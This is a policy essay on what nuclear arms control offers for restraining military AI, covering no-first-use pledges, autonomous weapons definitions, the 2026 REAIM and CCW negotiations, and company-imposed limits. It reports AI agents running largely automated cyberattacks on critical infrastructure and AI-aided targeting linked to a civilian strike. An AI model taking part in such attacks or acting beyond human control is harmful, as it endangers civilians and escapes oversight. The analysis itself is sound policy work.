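# Lessons from nuclear arms control for military AI: no-first-use pledges and restrictions on attacking critical infrastructure

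## Nuclear restraints and military AI: the background

Arms control is the practice of agreeing on limits to which weapons a state may develop or own, where it may deploy them, and when it may use them. Some limits are legally binding, while others depend on a leader's promise. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, developed much of the modern practice to limit nuclear weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) base arms control on the economist Thomas Schelling's premise that war is not a zero-sum game, so even enemies can both gain by agreeing not to do certain things.

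Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find targets, guide drones and break into networks, but no set of limits comparable to those on nuclear weapons covers these uses. People who want to write such limits often look to nuclear arms control because it is the longest record of hostile great powers restraining themselves.

### Four kinds of restraint

The most familiar nuclear restraints are limits on numbers. Under New START, the last treaty to cap US and Russian strategic (roughly, long-range) nuclear forces, each country could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each side could also inspect the other's nuclear bases at short notice. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes these terms.

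Promises about use restrict what a state does with its weapons without limiting the weapons themselves. The best known is the no-first-use pledge, a promise not to use a given weapon unless the other side has used it first. China and India have made this pledge for nuclear weapons. Such pledges are part of a state's declaratory policy, its public statements about when it would use a weapon. A state's posture, which is how it equips, deploys and readies its forces, shows what it can do and may not match its declaratory policy. Tannenwald (2020) argues in *Life beyond Arms Control* that a no-first-use pledge is credible only if the forces behind it are suited solely to retaliation.

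Target restrictions prohibit attacks on certain places or systems, whatever weapon is used. In 1988, for example, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement was not meant to stop either country from building nuclear weapons, and both continued to do so.

Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The best-known example is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Another is the 1988 US-Soviet agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, so that a test would not be mistaken for an attack.

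Any of these restraints can be set out in a treaty or adopted informally, and informal restraints have sometimes achieved more. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that they would pull back tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield. According to Tannenwald, they withdrew about 17,000 of them without a treaty or any means of verification. But nothing obliges the next government to keep an informal commitment. A treaty is legally binding, so the parties are more likely to carry out its awkward provisions, especially inspections.

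### Deterrence and the incentive to go first

A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear exchange, usually with the aim of destroying the other side's nuclear forces before they can be launched. Retaliation, or a second strike, is a response with the forces that survive. Deterrence means persuading an adversary that it would lose more than it gained by attacking, and between nuclear powers it rests mostly on the threat to retaliate. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who remark that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens". This makes it hard to study, because an attack may not occur for many reasons.

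Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. A glossary that Brookings (2024) prepared for its unofficial talks with Chinese experts describes a related concept, strategic stability, as "an impermanent condition" because new weapons can undo it even when the two sides' weapon totals stay equal.

Some simplified arithmetic shows how. Suppose two countries each keep 100 missiles in silos, and destroying one silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and then faces the other 50 missiles with nothing left. If every missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles are enough to destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker still has 80 in hand. With ten warheads per missile, whoever waits loses everything, and both governments know it. A leader who wants no war may then start one out of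 fear that the other side is about to. Both superpowers did load more warheads onto their missiles during the Cold War, and Fujimoto and Benz count this among the changes that destabilised deterrence and brought on the era of arms control. (Missile submarines, which an attacker cannot easily find, kept the real balance from being as fragile as the one in the example.)

A no-first-use pledge addresses this fear. Tannenwald argues that an American pledge would make Russia or China less likely to misjudge a crisis and act early. AI could add to the same fear. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time people have to exercise judgement, and that commanders under pressure may simply choose from options an algorithm has drawn up.

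### What military AI covers

An AI-enabled weapon or system is any military system that uses AI for some of its functions, even if a person makes the final decision. The term "autonomous weapon" is much narrower and covers only weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Most AI-enabled systems that armed forces use today are not autonomous weapons.

Target recommendation software sifts intelligence and proposes what to strike. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), AI-enabled systems centred on Maven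 combined hundreds of intelligence sources to generate the target recommendations, and Anthropic's language model Claude supplied an extra layer of reasoning.

Autonomous drones are making the broad category harder to distinguish from the narrow one. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that use AI to recognise a target, navigate and steer themselves to it, which helps when jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, still describes the drones in combat as semi-autonomous. She judges that machines that choose and attack targets on their own do not yet dominate the battlefield, but thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years.

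In AI-run cyber operations, software agents do the work of breaking into networks. In October 2026 a China-linked group known as Vapor Panda used an AI-powered tool called Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days, according to figures from the security firm CrowdStrike cited in Sabin's *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (2026). A CrowdStrike executive added that such tools still need weaknesses to exploit. Some of those weaknesses are in critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals, finance and communications. Switzerland has confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, of which four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

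AI that supports command gathers and passes on information so that commanders and crews can act sooner. This is the least dramatic use and probably the hardest to object to. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command says AI has cut the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made American crews safer over Iran.

It will be hard to restrict one of these uses without affecting another, because they share software. Maven both recommends targets and combines many kinds of data for commanders. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A senior Pentagon official told a conference that Maven's users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel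 use Maven Smart System*).

### In, on and out of the loop

These systems are usually classified by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets with nobody supervising, or nobody able to intervene.

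The Brookings glossary's definition of "autonomous weapons", which comes from a Pentagon directive, expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. An agreement restricting "autonomous weapons" would therefore cover the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, even if its drafters had in mind only weapons that no one can recall, and most navies would refuse to sign it. In cyberspace, software already operates without a human operator. Google has reported what it considers the first fully automated AI cyberattack, carried out by Russian-speaking hackers (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026).

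Human review is also a weaker safeguard when the reviewer has too little time. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators get an exceedingly short window to review the intelligence behind each proposed strike, and that mistakes will follow. Many people worked on the Iran target list at once, and presumably for weeks beforehand, so nobody had only 86 seconds per target. But on the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials have confirmed American involvement, and accounts of the cause mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is still unclear how much the software contributed.

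For this reason the more useful term is human control, meaning a person's real ability to understand, authorise and stop a use of force. The Brookings glossary lists three conditions for "meaningful" human control: an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of trained people. A person who approves an attack based on an outdated file meets neither of the first two conditions but is still in the loop. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor, however, that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision. The Minab case partly supports his view, since an old database error does damage in either case.

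### Where things stand in late 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but it had stopped working properly well before then. The United States and Russia halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation while promising to stay within the treaty's limits. According to NTI, the US State Department detected no Russian breakout, but without inspections it could not confirm that Russia was respecting the warhead limit.

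In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year. The United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired, and President Donald Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Russia then declared that it would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did. China, which the Pentagon estimates has somewhat over 600 warheads, declined to join disarmament talks. UN Secretary-General Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General* (2026) that no binding limits covered the two largest strategic arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

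Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were a good thing, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It would be unwise to rely much on either statement. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, and that five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

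No treaty has ever governed military AI. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, written by a Harvard study group, found no global agreement on it, only a patchwork of non-binding principles. Armies are learning in Ukraine and the Middle East what the technology can do, and they will be reluctant to give up any use that has proved effective.

### The questions a drafter must answer

Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list some reasons why AI makes a harder subject than nuclear weapons did. Private companies lead its development. It is digital, so it needs none of the vast and visible plant that a nuclear arsenal does. It also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Inspectors can count missile silos, but nobody can count copies of a program. Limits on numbers, the centrepiece of nuclear arms control, are therefore the least promising thing to borrow,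 and more of the work falls on promises about use, protected targets and confidence-building measures. Someone drafting an agreement of that sort has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What should the agreement restrict, and which states must be in it for it to be worth having?
2. What have nuclear no-first-use pledges achieved? Did rivals believe them?
3. What do "first" and "use" mean when the weapon is a drone that picks its own target?
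4. Which power stations, waterworks and hospitals should be off limits to physical attack, and how precisely must the text name them?
5. Can a similar promise hold against cyberattack, given that states gain hidden access to each other's networks in peacetime (pre-positioning) and that attribution, establishing who carried out an attack, is slow?
6. How can nuclear-armed states keep AI out of launch decisions, and away from the warning and communication systems on which those decisions depend?
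7. Whom does a commander call when an autonomous system has done something that nobody ordered?
8. How would either side know that the other was keeping its word?
9. Which of the nuclear lessons survive all this, and which should a drafter leave behind?

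## Deciding what to restrict and which states must agree

No government will give up all military AI, because the term covers software that schedules truck repairs as well as drones that hunt soldiers. Drafters therefore have to choose particular uses to restrict, and the history of older weapons offers some guidance on which restrictions last. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) examines cases from ancient prohibitions to the modern treaties on landmines and cluster munitions to work out when a restraint is likely to hold.

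### A test drawn from past attempts

Under Scharre and Lamberth's test, a restraint must be both desirable and feasible. It is desirable if governments want to deny the weapon to their enemies more than they want to have it themselves. Governments decide this by weighing the weapon's military value against what Scharre and Lamberth call its "horribleness". A weapon has high military value if it is effective, does something no other weapon can do or could give a decisive advantage. It is horrible if it causes needless suffering, harms soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, threatens the political order or encourages states to strike first.

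When states decide whether to restrict a weapon, its military value usually matters more than how horrible it is. Lamberth and Scharre compare nuclear with chemical weapons in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* to show why. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet most of the world has renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. A nuclear arsenal gives a government more political power than anything else, and far more than chemical weapons do.

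Feasibility depends on four conditions:

- **A clear line.** Every party must know what the rule forbids, and the simpler the rule, the better.
- **The ability to comply.** Armed forces must be able to keep the rule in the middle of a war, and not break it by accident.
- **A way to check.** Inspectors can do this, but a state's own spies and satellites may be enough.
- **Few enough states.** The more governments an agreement needs, the harder it is to reach.

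The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof had already drawn up their own lists of factors, and both found that states are most reluctant to give up effective weapons.

### Lasers, submarines and bombers

The ban on blinding lasers is the most often cited success. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons in war, as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. The protocol forbids lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, rather than lasers above a certain power, so it does not depend on a forecast of how lasers will develop.

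The drafters of earlier bans made such forecasts and got them wrong. The pre-1914 ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany technically complied when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in the First World War.

A sceptic could argue that the ban on blinding lasers proves only that states will renounce weapons they do not need, since armies never much wanted these lasers. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree, writing that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, though they think it too simple to conclude that states will never give up a useful one. This matters for AI because many of the uses that alarm people do so because they are effective.

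States may stop following a rule that takes away their reason for having a weapon, as Germany did with submarines. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to follow this rule early in the First World War. But a submarine on the surface is an easy target, even for a lightly armed merchant ship, and Germany soon stopped complying.

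The attempt to spare cities from bombing failed for other reasons. A 1907 convention prohibited the bombardment of "undefended" cities, on the assumption that air defences would work much better than they did. When the Second World War began, Britain and Germany at first attacked only military targets, mostly because each feared retaliation. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side held back again. A single navigation error ended the restraint, and an autonomous weapon can make the same kind of error with no pilot aboard to notice it.

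Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the record that complete bans survive war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The US-Soviet nuclear treaties worked despite being intricate, but they needed only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime. Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that states comply mainly because they fear retaliation. The political scientist James Morrow studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led the other to violate the rule too. He concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." An agreement's legal status seems to matter much less. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while an informal arrangement among exporters has limited the trade in missiles.

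Of these cases, the submarine rule is the closest to the current argument about drones. Requiring a person to approve every strike would take away the advantage of AI guidance and make each side's drones depend on the radio link its enemy is jamming, much as the old rule made submarines surface within range of a ship's guns. Such a requirement might hold in peacetime or against an enemy with no jammers, but it would probably collapse within months in a war like the one in Ukraine.

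### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is fairly hopeful about what nuclear history offers. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), he draws three lessons from it, about norms, communities of experts and accidents.

Maas's lesson about norms is that an arms race is not inevitable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Many governments that could have built a bomb chose not to, and Maas gives part of the credit to norms that states wrote into lasting institutions, which made going nuclear look like the act of an outlaw. Proliferation was also limited because bombs are hard to make and because the United States promised to defend several of the countries most tempted to build one. Technical difficulty would not reinforce a norm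 against some military use of AI, and defense promises might not either.

Maas argues that an organised community of specialists can bring about arms control that governments would not have reached alone. The usual example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American scientists had worked out that defences would only push the other side into building more missiles, which was not obvious to most politicians. They pressed the point on Soviet colleagues at private meetings years before the two governments accepted it. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to play a similar part now. One difficulty is that many of the people who best understand the technology work for companies that sell it to armed forces.

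The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for failures that are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact quickly and in complicated ways. Small faults combine unexpectedly, and extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. Nuclear forces received more money and attention than almost any other system, yet they still produced false alarms and near-disasters. Maas expects the same of many military uses of AI, and concludes that a promise of "meaningful human control" is largely inadequate as an assurance. If he is right, some states will break an AI agreement without intending to, as the German bombers did over London, and an agreement that treats every breach as deliberate will not last long.

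The main argument against comparing military AI with nuclear weapons is that nuclear weapons can be controlled through their materials. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for one bomb. Producing even that much takes a reactor and a chemical plant, which few states own and which inspectors can visit.

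AI has no such ingredient. Private companies and universities develop most of it, largely for civilian customers, and anyone with a copy of a program can make another for almost nothing. The software a delivery drone uses to recognise a doorstep is similar to the software an armed drone uses to recognise a trench. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and doubt that any attempt to "bottle up" the technology would succeed. They add that a treaty declaring "No AI" would be about as useful as a nineteenth-century treaty declaring "No industrialization", since nobody could say what it covered.

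AI's closest equivalent to fissile material is computing hardware, and restricting it has been suggested as one possible way to verify an agreement. This could help with the largest models, which need many specialised chips, but it would do little about drones, whose guidance software runs on cheap chips that are already widespread.

Because so many countries can acquire AI, more of them have to agree for a restriction to have much effect. Governments are also reluctant to give up military uses of AI when nobody yet knows how valuable some of them will be. But the spread of AI still leaves room for some restrictions. The European treaties of 1868 to 1936 on gas, bullets, aircraft, submarines and warships limited what armies built with chemistry and the internal combustion engine, or how they used the result, without restricting the technologies themselves. Chemistry is a highly general-purpose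 technology, yet the ban on chemical weapons is among the more successful arms control agreements. It would be sensible for drafters to restrict particular weapons and acts rather than AI itself.

### Four candidates

The ratings below apply Scharre and Lamberth's criteria to four uses of AI that states might restrict. They are rough judgements, and military commanders would dispute some of them.

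| Candidate | Military value | Horror or disruption | Clear line? | Way to check? | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | High and rising, because they keep working under jamming | High: a machine decides which person to kill | Fairly clear, except for people in vehicles and buildings | Poor: a drone looks the same whoever picks its target | Many, since armed drones are cheap to build |
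| Drone swarms | High, because numbers can overwhelm defences | High if aimed at people or cities, lower at sea | Poor: no agreed number or degree of coordination makes a swarm | Partial: observers can count drones but not see how they share decisions | Many |
| AI-run cyberattacks | High, and useful short of open war | Depends on the target, and severe for hospitals or power | Poor for the method, better for the target | Very poor, because attribution is slow | Very many, and criminals have the tools too |
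| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Low for the final order, higher for early warning | Extreme | Clear for the final order, blurred for advice and warning | Poor: the software sits inside the most secret systems a state has | Nine |

A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is the most promising of the four restrictions, even though outsiders could hardly check compliance. Few leaders want a machine to take the decision from them, so they would be giving up something they do not value, as states did when they banned blinding lasers. A state that cheated would gain little and would endanger itself. However, a government may value automated launch if it fears that a first strike would kill everyone entitled to order retaliation.

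Autonomous weapons aimed at people are the most contested candidate for restriction. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons that would, among other things, outlaw those that target people. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that users probably will not know "who or what will be struck, or when and where." A ban on machines that select people as targets would be simple, which the record suggests is an advantage. It would also let navies keep the automatic guns that shoot down missiles and let armies go on developing autonomous weapons against radars and tanks, so it would be much narrower than a ban on autonomy.

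A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still require states to give up a lot. Infantry are a main target of the drones flying over Ukraine, and an army short of soldiers will not easily give up a weapon that finds enemy infantry by itself. Tanks raise another problem because they have people inside. Drafters would have to say whether the rule protects only people whom the machine detects as people, and each such clause would make the ban more complicated.

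Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed going further by also prohibiting weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and requiring states to keep such control over all other autonomous weapons. The principle is hard to dispute, but it is weaker as a rule for rivals at war, because control comes in degrees and each side will judge its own control more generously than its enemy's.

Lamberth and Scharre note that states may find it easier to ban weapons before armies rely on them, which favours an early attempt. By McAuliffe's estimate, states may have only a few years to do this, and opposition to a ban will grow as more armies buy fully autonomous drones and train to use them.

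Drone swarms are a poor candidate for restriction, mainly because they are hard to define. Ten drones presumably count as a swarm if they divide up targets among themselves, but not if each has its own pilot. A salvo of missiles that share targeting data might then count too, and few navies would agree to give up such missiles. It would be easier to restrict what swarms may attack.

The same holds for cyberattacks. Whether a person or a program typed the commands made little difference to the organisations that Vapor Panda attacked. A hospital usually cannot tell how much of an attack an AI agent carried out, even when it knows that someone has shut down its systems. It is therefore easier to judge whether a state has kept a pledge not to attack hospitals than a pledge not to use AI in attacking them.

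Morrow's finding about retaliation suggests that an agreement needs only the states whose violations would lead the others to abandon it. For nuclear launch decisions, these are the nine nuclear powers, though even the largest three would be a good start. For drones, they vary by region, because governments worry much more about their likely enemies than about armies on other continents. India and Pakistan agreed between themselves not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Two rivals could make a similar agreement about autonomous weapons, although it would not bind the armed groups involved in many such rivalries.

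### The summit in Spain

So far, governments have mostly tried to negotiate with all countries at once. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), for example, aim for voluntary principles. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action".

The next summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The declaration sets out 20 principles but is not legally binding. It affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training. Signatories also agree to share information on how they oversee military AI, but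 only "where consistent with national security".

The declaration, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), requires no state to give up a weapon. It opens with the statement that military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security". It is closer to a confidence-building measure than to a restriction, which makes the low number of signatures more significant. Delegates in A Coruña blamed the low number on tension between the United States and its European allies, which had made some governments wary of joint statements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, said that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government would like responsible limits but does not want to be bound while its adversaries are free.

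Other countries signed later, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has grown to 45. It includes Ukraine and Turkey, which both know a great deal about drones, and Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons. The other six nuclear powers are not on it: the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and North Korea. Drafters can use the list to see who might join a stronger agreement, but it contains very few pairs of likely enemies.

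### The review conference in Geneva

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a more formal forum with 128 parties, including the United States and Russia. The main treaty is a framework, and states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and 111 had joined the one on blinding lasers by May 2026. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal.

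Since 2024 a group of government experts had been working under instructions from the parties to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. Its Dutch chair circulated successive drafts, and in September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

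Delegations kept cutting the text to reach consensus. Belgium warned the others against a "consensus spree" of deleted paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. The report that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. The description excludes any case in which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the specific target and the moment. It would therefore seem to exclude many of the drones now flying over Ukraine, which home in on a target that a pilot has already picked.

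The report also lists measures that states should take to comply with international humanitarian law, the law on how armies may fight. They should use such weapons only under responsible human command, and should suitably limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation. As far as feasible, they should be able to switch the weapon off. Nobody may transfer responsibility to a machine. The Red Cross pointed out that the experts had not agreed on what to prohibit and had mostly restated general principles of law. Its complaint is fair, because each army can interpret a phrase like "suitably limit" for itself, and partial rules have a poor record in wartime.

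All 128 parties could then decide what to do with the report at the CCW's seventh review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The main proposals differed on what the experts should write and how long they should have, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a detailed Japanese account, sets out:

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
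| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted by the conference | An instrument whose legal status stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

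The United States argued in a working paper that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing law governs autonomous weapons.

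The American point about revision is somewhat persuasive, given what happened to the rules on gas and submarines. It is less persuasive against a ban based on purpose, like the one on lasers, which has needed no revision in three decades. The claim that existing law is enough also leaves open what that law requires of a machine, which most of the other delegations wanted to settle.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. On 29 October, in the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states voted for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. But the seven countries that wanted a protocol in a single year left its content open. Their proposal named no specific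 prohibition and used the experts' elements as a starting point, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

The conference went badly from the first day, when Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority backed Peru's plan for a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening other delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the text through the last night. On Friday afternoon the draft provided for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

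At about two in the morning, the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates heard that its head of delegation had no authority from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the text no longer contained either phrase.

Under the mandate that the parties finally adopted, the experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that specifies which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The experts are to consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether states need to codify it or develop it further. In their report, due in 2028, they must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether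 states should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and they too must work by consensus.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", and it goes beyond the old mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" was probably worse than the absence of the word "binding", which has drawn most of the criticism. Informal agreements have held in the past when the line was clear and each side feared retaliation. A binding protocol that only repeated general principles would give rivals nothing definite to hold each other to.

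Many campaigners now want to move negotiations out of the CCW. Human Rights Watch argued for this in 2022, blaming the forum's failure on its consensus rule, its lack of deadlines and common purpose, and threats to inclusivity. Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves or through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. States negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, and Lamberth and Scharre count both as successes.

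The weakness of that route is that the strongest military powers can stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because they feared Russia more than the stigma of withdrawal. Japan has reasoned similarly about autonomous weapons. In 2024 its government told the UN that it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, and that all the countries with advanced technology should take part. As 日本時事新聞 observes, a treaty without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons.

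A treaty among willing states could still stigmatize such weapons and put pressure on the companies that supply them, but it would not restrain the armies most likely to use them against each other. Restraining those armies requires an agreement narrow enough that the United States, Russia and China would each prefer it to no agreement, and a General Assembly vote cannot make them accept one.

### Limits set by suppliers

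Private companies make the most capable AI, so they can also write their own restrictions into the contracts under which armed forces use it. Anthropic tried to do this with the Pentagon, which wanted the right to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement on 26 February 2026 that today's AI was not reliable enough to power such weapons.

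The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would treat the company as a risk to the military supply chain. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI says its contract forbids using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

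Such terms have some value because a company knows its own model better than diplomats do and can build some limits into the product. The dispute also brought autonomous weapons to public attention shortly before the experts met in Geneva. But the limits were narrow as written. Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons did not cover recommending targets when a person makes the final decision, and Claude helped produce target recommendations in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. OpenAI's clause depends on Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can relax it by changing that policy.

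A customer who dislikes one company's terms can also switch to another company or download a model with no enforceable terms. A government's promise to a rival, by contrast, covers every supplier, and the rival can respond to a breach in kind. Russia and China are not parties to an American company's contract with the Pentagon, so they cannot enforce it and owe nothing in return. They will also rarely know whether the Pentagon is complying with it.

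## What no-first-use pledges have achieved

Governments have made no-first-use pledges about gas since 1925 and about nuclear weapons since 1964. No government has broken a nuclear pledge, but that is weak evidence that the pledges work, because the nuclear powers that never made one have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 either. A better test is whether rivals believed the pledges and planned differently because of them.

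### The promise about gas

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 is in effect a no-first-use pledge, though it is not worded as one. Its parties accept a ban on using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war, extend it to bacteriological weapons and "agree to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2026) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that because the parties made their promise to each other, the protocol works as a contract and lapses when one side breaks it. The victim may then use gas too. The protocol also did not restrain parties fighting a state that had not joined, a colony or an insurgent group.

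Many governments made this explicit through reservations, which limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France declared in 1926 that the protocol bound it only towards other parties, and not towards any enemy whose forces or allies ignored the rules. Britain, the Soviet Union and China entered similar reservations. According to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the United States and the Netherlands promised never to use biological weapons against another party but kept the right to use gas in response to a gas attack. NTI elsewhere describes the overall result as a no-first-use agreement.

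The protocol let every state keep its stockpile, so retaliation was always possible. In the Second World War the major combatants did not use gas against each other, although chemists had developed nerve gases far deadlier than the gases used at Ypres. The protocol was only part of the reason, since the United States also held back and did not ratify it until 1975. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan in China and Iraq against Iran, the enemy had little or no gas of its own.

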